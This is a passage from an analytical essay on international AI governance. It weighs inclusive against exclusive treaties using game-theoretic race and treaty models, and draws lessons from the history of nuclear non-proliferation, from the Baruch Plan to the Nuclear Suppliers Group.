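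Ho and colleagues doubt that access alone would achieve much, because many countries also lack the infrastructure, training and local businesses to use AI well. They also warn that the systems best able to protect members, for example by finding flaws in their software, would probably derive from general-purpose models that could do great harm if they spread. Benefit sharing is therefore safest with modest or specialised systems, but a government that fears losing a race may not accept those as compensation.

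### Early seats for the Global South

Adan wrote shortly before Britain hosted the first AI summit in November 2023. She was concerned with the Global South, loosely the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Much of the discussion was then taking place in groups of mostly rich countries, such as the G7 and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). She concedes that a few countries host nearly all the leading companies. Rules that a small group writes can also spread. The European Union's data protection law influenced legislation elsewhere, and more than 130 countries eventually joined a minimum tax plan that began in the OECD and the G20.

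She counters that capabilities only a few countries have today will spread to many more, whose governments will then have to apply the rules. If the first agreement focuses on stopping the spread of technology, those countries may see it as an obstacle to their development. China could offer them a different forum, and had already announced an AI study group within the BRICS group of emerging economies. Some of these countries also have relevant expertise, such as in gathering and labelling training data. They will also live with the effects of AI whether or not anyone consults them.

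Adan's historical examples are the Multilateral Agreement on Investment, which OECD members negotiated in the 1990s to protect foreign investors, and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, which covered fake goods and copyright. Rich countries led both, and Adan writes that both "seemingly faltered" because excluded countries came to distrust them. But both also lost support among the countries that had negotiated them. France withdrew from the investment talks in 1998, and the European Parliament rejected the anti-counterfeiting agreement in 2012. Exclusion may have contributed, but these cases don't show that wider membership would have saved either agreement.

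The tax plan and the data protection law suggest that outsiders will accept rules they did not write if refusing would hurt them enough. Making access to chips depend on joining could have the same effect in AI. Scher and colleagues rely on this effect when they predict that a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly all other states. Adan's argument raises doubts about how long such acceptance would last. A government that joined mainly to get chips would have less reason to stay once it could make its own or training needed fewer of them.

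### Weak rules, vetoes and delay

Critics of inclusion expect a larger group to agree on less and take longer to do so. Ho and colleagues accept that international standard-setting tends to be slow and suggest that a small group might have to deal with urgent risks first, but they warn that this group may find it harder to enlist other countries later. Nuclear inspections also took time to agree. Belfield notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency agreed its model for inspections only thirteen years after its founding.

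The treaty led by the United States and China keeps the deciding group as small as possible, but a veto can still weaken it. Suppose the ban on research fails and training becomes three times more efficient each year. After two years, a run of 10²⁴ operations would produce what takes 9 × 10²⁴ today. The Council would need to lower the limit ninefold to keep it equally strict, and one member could veto the change, although the same veto protects against a hasty loosening of the rules.

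One reply is to admit states in stages. Scher and colleagues sketch a path that begins with the United States and China jointly declaring that they will not be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections. They would then exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems and announce large training runs in advance. Next, they would test inspection methods and bring in more countries before the ban took effect. At each step, a government could see whether the other had kept a small promise before relying on a larger one.

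But the stages take time, and the ban becomes harder to verify as models improve. The draft mainly regulates training because, in August 2025, finished models did not seem able to advance AI research much. If they can, inspectors must also monitor how people use existing models, which is more intrusive and perhaps impossible to do well. This problem has become more pressing. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), identifies the automation of AI research as the capability most likely to develop too fast for any fixed schedule for reviewing standards.

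### Secrets, and members who join to cheat

Inspectors may learn things that help their own country. Concern about trade secrets has blocked arms control before. According to Belfield, American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention to protect their secrets. He would have inspectors visit only the largest data centres and check randomly chosen chips for tampering. Under the Scher draft, inspectors could read training code and data only under supervision, and could not take any storage devices away.

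Leakage is a greater problem for the milder plans. Under the ban, inspectors would watch training that was well below the frontier and used methods from an approved list, so they would learn few new secrets. If frontier development continues, as Ho and colleagues and Belfield envisage, the facilities that most need inspection are also the most sensitive.

A state might also join to obtain technology and then leave. The Scher draft would therefore let members sell chips to one another fairly freely, but require the Council's consent for sales of chip-making machines. Chips become obsolete in a few years, while a factory can keep making them for much longer.

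Secret training is harder to prevent. Scher and colleagues believe smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and one million H100s into China, and they are unsure whether intelligence services could find a cluster of 1,000. A cluster of that size could reach the 10²⁴ limit in about twelve days but would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶. The low limit therefore leaves a margin for catching cheats, provided better algorithms don't eliminate that margin.

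A government willing to cheat as a member of the agreement would probably also develop AI outside it, where it would have no inspectors to avoid. Admitting it is therefore worse than leaving it out only if membership gives it something it lacked, such as chips or know-how, or makes the other members less watchful.

That is an argument for sharing safety research first and withholding research that makes models more capable. Ho and colleagues propose an international project, similar to the physics laboratory CERN, that would give safety researchers compute and access to advanced models. They warn that companies may not grant enough access and that the project might draw scarce experts away from the laboratories where they are most useful.

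It is also not always clear what is safe to share with a rival. Belfield expects government safety institutes to exchange collections of dangerous answers from models, and even the dates on which companies plan to start training, and a rival could learn from both. Methods for testing models would be easier to share, and both sides would need them for any later treaty.

### Companies that help to write the rules

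Governments that bring developers into rule-making risk capture, in which an industry bends the rules to its own advantage. An article in Lawfare argues that private companies are already setting the agenda for AI and drafting their own guidelines. They are unusually well placed to bend the rules because they know more about their models than any regulator does. Belfield estimates that governance of frontier AI can focus on five to ten companies, which makes supervision easier but leaves officials dependent on a few sources of information.

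In 2026 OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a plan for federal regulation in the United States. It recommends a national framework based on existing state laws, a stronger federal centre for testing models, and a programme to make society more resilient. According to a paper from the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), most early commentary focused on why OpenAI had written the plan. The paper instead examines what would make the plan work. It finds that the plan is a sequence, although it looks like a list of obligations, because important requirements depend on earlier steps that OpenAI does not state.

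Who wrote a proposal doesn't settle whether it is a good one. A company can propose a good rule for selfish reasons, as critics of Anthropic's testing proposal have suggested. It can also support a demanding rule that never takes effect because nobody has built the institution that would apply it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* had eleven authors, including three from Google DeepMind and one from OpenAI. Those affiliations are a reason to read its proposals carefully, but they don't refute them.

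Governments can use what companies know without letting the companies judge their own compliance. ARI wants developers to send the federal government confidential quarterly reports on how far they have automated AI research, with figures that auditors can check, and to report important changes within four business days. It argues that there is no real transparency if only developers can tell whether a standard still fits the most advanced models. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, likewise argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that independent auditors can check. However, because the reports ARI proposes would be confidential, the public would still have to rely on the government's account.

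The Scher draft gives companies no seat, but it does not remove the danger of favouritism. The director of the technical body could exempt projects from the training limits if neither the United States nor China objected. Companies would press their own governments to obtain exemptions, and the two governments could trade them.

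## What formal models and simulation games show

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Two papers from November 2026 use it to reach apparently opposite conclusions about AI. Martin and Kelly hold that restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan 2026) argues that each AI developer gains by pressing ahead whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone held back. The disagreement comes from the payoffs, meaning how much each actor is assumed to value each outcome, and Dasdan says his conclusion holds only if AI developers have the payoffs he describes. A mathematical error is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because Dasdan had a computer check his proofs.

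Formal models show what follows from the incentives they assume, but they can't show that the US and Chinese governments have those incentives. They can also reveal that a familiar argument depends on a condition its supporters never mentioned.

### More racers, and more knowledge of them

The best-known model of an AI race is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, so when e is 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

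When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety slightly is more likely to win but takes on extra risk in the cases where it would have won anyway. With n equal teams, those cases are only one in n, so a team has less to lose by cutting safety when there are more teams. The two effects balance at a safety level of μ/(en), or at full safety if that figure exceeds 1.

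The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, capabilities unknown | 50% | 80% |
| Enmity 1, capabilities public | 67% | 83% |
| Enmity 0.5, capabilities unknown | 0% | 60% |
| Enmity 0.5, capabilities public | 42% | 67% |

Fewer teams make the race safer in every row, which supports exclusion. But enmity matters about as much. If capabilities are public, cutting the field from five teams to two while doubling the enmity between those two would leave the risk at 67 percent. The model also makes exclusion look better than it is, because it assumes the three excluded teams stop developing AI, whereas real ones may carry on as holdouts. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, which reduces their number without creating outsiders.

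Adding teams raises the risk except in one case. If each team knows only its own capability, and skill matters much more than cutting corners on safety, extra teams lower the risk. This is because only weak teams cut corners under those conditions, and a weak team rarely wins against many rivals.

The effect of information is more awkward for supporters of inclusion. When all capabilities are public, the leader's precautions depend on its lead over the team in second place, and it drops them when it sees a rival close behind. Inspections and shared reports could show states how close their rivals are. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that the effect can go either way, because states may also discover that they are far apart. A state that learns it is far behind may give up, and one that has been overestimating its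 rival may stop sacrificing so much safety for speed. However, the teams in both models race without an agreement, whereas inspectors would normally be checking compliance with one.

### When a state would stop for its own sake

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a disaster is usually worse than losing the race, but no worse than losing to a rival at maximum enmity. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) drop that limit in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to find out when a state would accept a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest.

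Roussel and colleagues model two states that each either pause or race. A state that wins safely gets 1. If its rival wins safely, it gets 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control of its AI, both states get −C. A state that pauses takes no risk and may still win. A state that races is faster, but if it wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. They took the 15 percent from surveys of AI researchers. In one of these surveys, between 38 and 51 percent of more than 2,700 respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or higher.

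The results depend on how large C has to be before a state prefers to pause. The table shows this threshold, calculated from the paper's formulas. Unless otherwise noted, the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything (W = 1) and uncertainty about what superintelligence requires is low (0.1 on the paper's scale).

| Situation | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause even if the rival races |
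|---|---|---|
| Equal states | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| More uncertainty (0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| A state slightly ahead (by 0.1) | 0.4 | 4.3 |
| A state slightly behind (by 0.1) | 2.8 | 13.4 |

In the first row, defeat is worth 0 and victory 1, so a C of 1.6 means that catastrophe is 1.6 times as far below defeat as victory is above it. If both governments put C below 1.6, both race. If both put it above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. In between, a government pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects the other to race, so either a mutual pause or a race can last. A government that regards losing control of AI as the end of its country would surely put C above 1.6, but unless it also put C above 8.9, it would pause only if it trusted the other to do the same.

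A lead makes the state in front more willing to pause and the state behind less willing, because racing is the laggard's best chance of catching up. When the gap is 0.2 and C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races. This weakens the case for gaining a lead over China and then slowing down, unless the lead is so long that the laggard can't take advantage of the pause.

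The model's results are sensitive to the assumed 15 percent risk from racing. If that risk were 1.5 percent, equal states would need a C of about 3.6 rather than 1.6 to agree to pause. The model also uses one number to set both a racer's extra speed and its extra danger, though the two need not rise together.

Roussel and colleagues argue that people's estimates of C are rising. They cite open letters, the safety summits of 2023 and 2024, and a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future. This evidence shows that concern is widespread, but it doesn't show how American or Chinese leaders would weigh catastrophe against defeat. Two of the paper's authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which organised a public call in 2025 to prohibit superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues admit that their game has only two players and is played once, and they expect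 that a moratorium would be harder to sustain with more players.

### Paying a laggard in knowledge

A leader might also persuade its rival to stop by sharing some of its discoveries. In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager model a bargain in which the laggard gives up the most dangerous research in return. The two states build up knowledge over many rounds, and at some unknown point one more discovery produces "transformative AI" and ends the race. Research also causes accidents that harm both. Under the bargain, the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap stays constant. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts researching, the race resumes for good.

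The bargain often depends on how far the laggard is behind the leader. In one worked case, where the stakes of winning are high, it holds only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. A laggard one discovery behind would rather race. One that is three or more behind poses so little threat that the leader would rather keep its knowledge to itself. If everyday advances in AI bring smaller rewards, a laggard that is far enough behind may drop out without being offered anything.

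Paying the laggard to stop racing works less well than sharing knowledge with it. Once the leader is far enough ahead, it has no reason to keep paying, and the laggard refuses the deal because it foresees this. A single large payment also fails, because the laggard can take it and keep racing. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard strong enough to punish a leader that breaks its word. Stafford and Trager find that the bargain can survive even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

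This complicates the case for chip controls. A government that widens its lead by denying chips to a rival may lose its reason to offer a deal, but sharing too much may give the rival a reason to race. Washington can't use the model to determine which mistake it is closer to making, because nobody can convert "two discoveries" into months of lead or numbers of chips. A deal also requires the laggard to accept that the leader will reach transformative AI first, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect superpowers to reject that condition.

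According to *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, doesn't use a risky technology until it has caught up. A laggard that is both capable and highly hostile may not wait, and this is closer to how most people in this debate describe China.

### Why voluntary treaties stay small

*A Theory of International Cooperation*, by the economist Scott Barrett (1998), bears on how many states would join an agreement to limit AI. It studies treaties that have to be self-enforcing because no world government can make a state sign or stay, and concludes that such treaties attract nearly every state only when there is little to gain from cooperating.

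One of his examples has five identical countries. A country that cooperates gives up 4 and adds 3 to every country's payoff, including its own. A country that cooperated alone would lose 1, so none does. If two countries sign a treaty, each receives 6 and gives up 4, for a gain of 2, while the three outsiders each gain 6. A third country would gain only 5 by joining, so it stays out. The treaty stops at two members and produces a total gain of 22, compared with 55 if all five cooperated.

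If all five signed, a threat to end the treaty if anyone left would not be credible. After one departure, the other four would still gain 8 each by continuing and nothing by stopping, so they would continue, and the country that left would get 12 instead of 11. In another of Barrett's examples, 150 countries can all cooperate because the cost to each is 149 and the benefit from each country's effort is only 1. A single departure would wipe out the gain for everyone else, which makes the threat to stop credible, but the treaty is worth only 1 to each country.

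Barrett's result applies to benefits that no country can be denied, such as a stable climate, and his calculations assume that every country's effort adds to the total. AI may differ in both respects. Members can refuse to sell chips to outsiders. And if one uncontrolled AI system could ruin everybody, as Eurasia Group believes, the others would have little reason to hold back once a single capable state left. Each member would know that leaving would end the treaty, which makes a universal treaty easier to sustain but also more fragile, since one doubtful member could end it.

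### Clubs that penalise outsiders

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, accepts the problem Barrett describes and proposes a remedy. In a simple version of his climate model with ten identical countries and no penalties, the countries form five separate pairs. The average carbon price is twice what countries would choose alone, but only a fifth of the efficient level. He then adds a club whose members adopt a common minimum carbon price and penalize non-members with a uniform tariff, perhaps 2 percent, on all imports from them. He calculates that a fairly low tariff would bring most countries in, as long as the agreed carbon price was no higher than about $50 a ton.

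The penalty works for two reasons. First, countries value trade for reasons unrelated to the climate, so the club can use it to change the costs and benefits of joining. In Nordhaus's figures, staying out would cost the United States $10 billion a year if every other region had joined. Second, members gain from charging a moderate tariff, so they aren't tempted to waive it for countries that stay out. Sanctions often don't benefit the countries that impose them. European sanctions on Russian energy companies, for example, also raise energy prices in Europe.

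An AI club that denied chips to outsiders would share the first advantage but not the second. Refusing a sale loses the seller revenue and gives the buyer a reason to build its own factories, so members would be tempted to cheat and the penalty might weaken over time. Nordhaus also wants trade law changed to forbid outsiders from retaliating, and China would be very unlikely to agree to that in a dispute about chips. The club method looks much stronger against countries that depend on imported chips than against China, the country most able to replace them.

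Nordhaus is also wary of sharing gains among members, which many AI proposals treat as helpful. Suppose three countries agree to divide a gain of 300 equally, and a majority can make an agreement. Two of them can then propose taking 110 each and leaving the third with 80. A majority can overturn any new division in the same way. He would exempt very poor countries from the obligations but otherwise avoid transfers. By the same reasoning, a plan to reward members with AI systems or compute would be safer with a fixed formula than with shares that members renegotiate.

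A club can set different requirements for different members. Iverson (2024) adds a second tier, whose members must charge a fixed fraction of the first tier's average carbon price or face tariffs. In his model, the stable first tier consists of the United States and the European Union. They set higher carbon prices than they otherwise would because each increase also raises the price the second tier must charge. The arrangement cuts emissions four and a half times as much as uncoordinated policy, but only a third as much as would be efficient.

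### Breadth against depth

Critics of inclusion expect an agreement with more members to be weaker, because the least willing can block a strict rule.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, argue that states can largely avoid this if a few that want deep cooperation start an organisation and admit others over time. Latecomers then have to decide whether to join an agreement that is already strict, instead of bargaining over its initial terms. The three researchers tested the idea on the European Union and twenty environmental agreements.

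Amodei's coalition of democracies follows this pattern, with standards first and new members later. The method brings in the most willing states first, which is a weakness for AI but not for a trade bloc, because the least willing states may be the most dangerous, and they continue to develop AI while they remain outside. The Scher draft instead starts with the two most capable states.

*Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan 2004) shows that the trade-off between broad membership and deep commitments arises when every member has to adopt the same level of policy. If members may commit to different levels, a reluctant state can join with a modest commitment and leave the others free to do more. This arrangement suits harms that add up, such as fraud committed with AI, and duties such as reporting accidents. It is less useful for a limit on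 dangerous training, because a higher limit for one member would allow the training that the others want to prevent.

### An illustration in numbers

None of these models directly compares a small coalition that has holdouts with a large one that spreads the technology. The table illustrates that comparison with invented figures. It gives the chance of at least one disaster in a year, assuming the developers' risks are independent.

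| Policy | Developers and yearly risk of each | Chance of a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | 10 at 1% | 9.6% |
| Exclusion, one holdout | 3 at 1%, 1 at 4% | 6.9% |
| Exclusion, two holdouts | 3 at 1%, 2 at 4% | 10.6% |
| Inclusion that spreads ability | 14 at 1% | 13.1% |
| The same, with safety methods that halve the risk | 14 at 0.5% | 6.8% |

Exclusion is better than inclusion with one holdout and slightly worse with two. If inclusion spreads the ability to build dangerous AI to four more developers, exclusion is better even with two holdouts. If the fourteen also share safety methods that halve each developer's risk, inclusion is better in both cases, though only barely with one holdout.

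Risks this small can be added together with little error. Exclusion removes seven developers with a 1 percent risk each, or about 7 percentage points in total, but adds the risk from holdouts. Two holdouts at 4 percent each add 8 points, so exclusion is safer only if each holdout's risk is below about 3.5 percent. The choice therefore depends on four quantities that nobody has measured for AI: how many excluded developers carry on, how much more dangerous exclusion makes them, how many new developers inclusion creates, and how much safer membership makes everyone.

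How long holdouts need to reach a dangerous level also matters. If they need five years, exclusion leaves only three developers posing a risk during that time, each at 1 percent a year, for a total of about 3 percent a year. These risks may not be independent, however. Developers who share methods may also share a flaw, and adding up their separate risks would then be misleading.

### Role-playing the race

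Simulation games replace the rational players assumed in the models with real people. In Intelligence Rising, a role-play exercise about the future of AI, teams act as governments and technology companies, including American and Chinese ones. They decide what to research, how much to spend on safety and whom to make deals with, while facilitators judge the results. Players have included policymakers, technology workers and researchers.

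*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on facilitators' experience of running 43 games over four years. Races between teams recurred and tended to destabilise the game. Teams also repeatedly reached international agreements but struggled to make them robust. Security against hacking often mattered a great deal, because a team could erase a rival's lead by stealing its technology. Good endings almost always required cooperation between teams that had strong reasons to compete.

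These observations fit the models, but they are weak evidence that the models are right. The designers built the danger of uncontrolled AI into the game, so reckless racing was likely to end badly. The findings come from what facilitators noticed, not from a controlled comparison. Players who come to an exercise about AI risk may be more worried than a cabinet would be, and they lose nothing real if their country falls behind.

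A better test would run one scenario many times and randomly assign teams to start inside or outside an agreement. If the outsiders cut safety more often, that would be some evidence for the higher risk that the illustration assigns to holdouts, though only for people playing a game. The existing exercises are good for finding moves that a simple model leaves out. For example, a team without access to a technology can steal it, and none of the race models described here allows for theft.

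## How nuclear weapons were contained

Soviet spies stole secrets of the American atomic bomb before the United States had finished building it, but the race models leave out theft. Nuclear history is one of the precedents people cite most often for AI, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from it.

The people in this history had their countries at stake, unlike players in a simulation, but it happened only once. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) study the years from 1943 to 1951 and call this the "n=1" problem. Because one large shock could have changed the outcome, they give it less weight than the records of how officials formed beliefs and made decisions. A single case can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens or what would have followed from a different choice.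 The records are also much fuller for Washington than for Moscow.

### Secrecy, and the break with Britain

Scientists were the first to keep others out. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded a colleague, Louis Turner, not to publish the idea for a plutonium bomb. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) suggests this may have changed history, because such a bomb doesn't require separating uranium isotopes and could have attracted Germany. Governments then took over. The Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, admitted Britain as a junior partner but told the Soviet Union nothing, although it was a wartime ally.

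Secrecy worked badly against the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had joined the Manhattan Project with the British team, passed information to Moscow. In August 1945 the US government itself published the Smyth Report, a primer on how the bomb worked. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, supported publication because he wanted to define what people could safely discuss. He thought the report would be of little use to the Soviets, but their secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies.

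Secrecy was more effective at keeping American officials uninformed. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, a war plan of January 1946 assumed that the air force had 196 bombs, when the whole country had about seven. Another plan assumed that the American monopoly would probably last until 1956. The science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. Their estimate was much closer, since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

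Secrecy also contributed to Britain's exclusion. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed to keep cooperating after the war, but few people in Washington knew about the agreement, and Truman ignored it when he found out. Groves and other officials doubted that the document was genuine even after London sent a photocopy, according to the UK Defence Journal. In April 1946 Britain proposed an interim arrangement. The United States, supported by Canada, objected that the arrangement would have to be reported under the UN Charter and so could not stay secret, according to a record published by the State Department's Office of the Historian.

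In August 1946 Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which ended nuclear cooperation with every other country from 1 January 1947. In January 1947 British ministers secretly decided to build their own bomb. Britain tested it off Australia on 3 October 1952 and tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1957. The United States amended the Act in 1958 and cooperation resumed, as Atomic Archive's *Britain Goes Nuclear* recounts.

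The Act probably made the British bomb slower and more expensive to build, but it didn't prevent it. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos and took home much of what they had learned. Exclusion was at most part of the reason Britain built the bomb, since Britain had started a programme before the United States did and its ministers also wanted the status the weapon would bring.

### International ownership and the Baruch Plan

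In early 1946 the State Department asked a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal how the world could control atomic energy. Its consultants, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, concluded that inspection alone would fail. Much of the work for peaceful and military purposes looks alike, so inspectors would constantly argue about what a plant was for, and national rivalry would make each argument worse.

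The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The authority would own all uranium and thorium mines and operate every dangerous plant, while states would run only harmless reactors. Inspectors could then treat any national uranium mine as a violation, whatever its purpose. The authority would spread its plants among countries in a "strategic balance" so that no single state could seize them all if the agreement collapsed.

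The Acheson-Lilienthal report had two serious weaknesses. It relied partly on "denaturing" reactor fuel to make it useless for weapons, which other scientists soon called impractical. It also left open whether the UN would destroy the existing American bombs or keep them.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had chosen largely because Congress would accept him, revised the report and presented it to a UN commission on 14 June 1946. He told the delegates that they faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, offered a rival plan.

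| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | A survey of Soviet resources | A ban on atomic weapons |
| American bombs | Given up at the end | Destroyed within three months |
| Violators | Swift international punishment, possibly by atomic attack | Each state punishes them under its own law |
| Security Council veto | Abolished for atomic matters | Kept |

Baruch made the veto his main issue. Zaidi and Dafoe think this was a mistake, because the veto had almost no strategic value. If a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, and no voting rule in the Security Council could settle that for them. Commerce secretary Henry Wallace said so publicly at the time.

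The order of steps mattered far more. Wallace pointed out that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium supplies. Baruch wanted the Soviet Union to reveal both first, while the United States kept its bombs. Washington could then have abandoned the deal with a list of targets in hand. The Soviet plan had the opposite fault, since it would have disarmed the United States before anyone had inspected the Soviet Union. The first steps that Scher and colleagues suggest for AI avoid this problem because the United States and China would make the same promise at the same time.

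In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice ended it. Zaidi and Dafoe believe it would have failed for any of several reasons. Stalin was determined to have a bomb and did not want foreign inspectors. Many American officials saw the bomb as a counter to the larger Soviet army and expected to keep their lead. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have shown it where to attack the Soviet Union. By the middle of 1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Better drafting would not have changed the outcome, though a more even balance of power might have.

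The failure is therefore weak evidence against international ownership, which nobody has tried. It is better evidence that a leader cannot expect a rival to accept a plan that protects the leader's advantage until the last stage.

Some Americans wanted to enforce the monopoly by attacking Soviet atomic sites, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening war. But the United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and didn't know where the important targets were. The public was tired of war, and officials who thought the Soviet programme was years behind saw no need to hurry. This bears on the deterrence that Hendrycks and colleagues propose for AI, because a state will not sabotage a project that it can't find or doesn't take seriously.

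### The bargain of 1968

France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, was meant to stop more states from following them. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five that had exploded a device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspection.

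In return, those members may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes and receive help with it. The treaty also commits all its members to negotiate towards disarmament in good faith. Many states also received protection from a superpower, which the treaty doesn't mention. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the treaty worked in large part because of these security guarantees and because of threats against states that refused to comply.

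The treaty required much less of the strongest states than Baruch's plan would have. Boudreaux, whose work Hatz reviews, argues that the treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading further. Cheating also mattered less to them because, as Emery-Xu and colleagues observe, the tenth country to get the bomb changes the balance of power far less than the first.

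The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, carries out the inspections. A member without nuclear weapons declares all its nuclear material. Inspectors compare its accounts with what they measure, and use seals and cameras to check that nobody has moved anything between visits. They aim to detect the loss of about 8 kilograms of plutonium, or of highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, which the agency treats as roughly enough for one weapon. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states decide which of their civilian sites to open to inspectors.

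This method can detect missing material but not hidden factories. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a member in good standing, had run a large secret weapons programme, some of it next to buildings they had been visiting. In 1997 the IAEA introduced an additional agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared sites. Most members have accepted it, but the treaty doesn't require them to.

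The International Atomic Energy Agency's 35-member board favours countries with advanced nuclear industries and fills its other seats by region. This gives states without nuclear weapons some say in how inspection works, but none over the arsenals of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) found that several international security institutions divide their seats in a similar way.

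The treaty sets no deadline for disarmament. The world's stock of warheads fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 in 2025, but none of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states has given up its weapons. Many other members regard this as a broken promise. The commitment to disarm would be the hardest part of the bargain to copy credibly in an AI treaty.

### A club for suppliers

In May 1974 India, which had never joined the treaty, exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States. Sharing the benefits of the technology had helped a state outside the treaty to arm.

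The main exporters responded by forming a group, later known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Seven of them, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975 to agree what they would sell and on what terms. France took part, although it did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992. The group had 48 members by 2025. It makes decisions by consensus, and its rules are not a treaty. Countries that only buy are not members. Since 1992, members have generally refused major nuclear exports to any non-nuclear state that doesn't open all its nuclear activities to inspection.

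In 2008 the United States persuaded the other members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group to exempt India from the group's export rule, although India still had nuclear weapons and had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect such exceptions in any nonproliferation scheme, because the powerful states that must enforce it also have partners to help and companies that want to sell.

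A club of chip suppliers would at least be smaller. Belfield notes that each item on the nuclear group's control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips are carried out by only one to three.

The Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan got around the suppliers' restrictions. In the 1970s he worked for a Dutch contractor and took home designs for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. He used them for Pakistan's bomb, then sold equipment and designs to Iran, Libya and North Korea. His network bought ordinary-looking parts from many companies and moved them through middlemen in Europe, Asia and the Gulf. In October 2003 the United States and its partners stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and Khan confessed on television the following February. By then the network had been selling for more than fifteen years, and a state that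 the exporters had tried to keep out had become the source of a second, unregulated supply chain.

### Forecasts and the record

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he could imagine a world in the 1970s with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. By the end of that decade there were about seven, counting Israel, and by 2025 there were nine. Emery-Xu and colleagues put the membership of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty at 190 in 2024.

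| What happened | Governments |
|---|---|
| Recognised by the treaty | United States, Russia, Britain, France, China |
| Armed without joining | India, Pakistan, Israel (which doesn't confirm that it has weapons) |
| Joined, then announced withdrawal and tested | North Korea |
| Built weapons and dismantled them | South Africa, which had six and joined in 1991 |
| Gave up weapons left by the Soviet Union | Belarus, Kazakhstan, Ukraine |
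| Dropped a programme or serious plans for one | Sweden, Switzerland, South Korea, Taiwan, Argentina, Brazil, Libya and others |

The history of nuclear weapons disproves the claim that no powerful technology can be held back for long, and also the strongest form of Suleyman's claim that containment is "not possible". Nuclear weapons were more than twenty years old when the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, yet only nine countries have them, four more than the treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states.

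It is unclear how much of that is due to the treaty. Kennedy was giving a warning to win support for a nuclear test ban, not making a careful prediction, and he was thinking of countries that would be able to build a bomb, many of which did not want one. Those that stopped had different reasons. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on it for defence, while South Africa's government was about to give up power at home. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that norms explain much of the restraint, because few countries have built a bomb even though doing so has become easier. Researchers cannot separate these causes using a single history, so they have turned to statistical comparisons of many countries.

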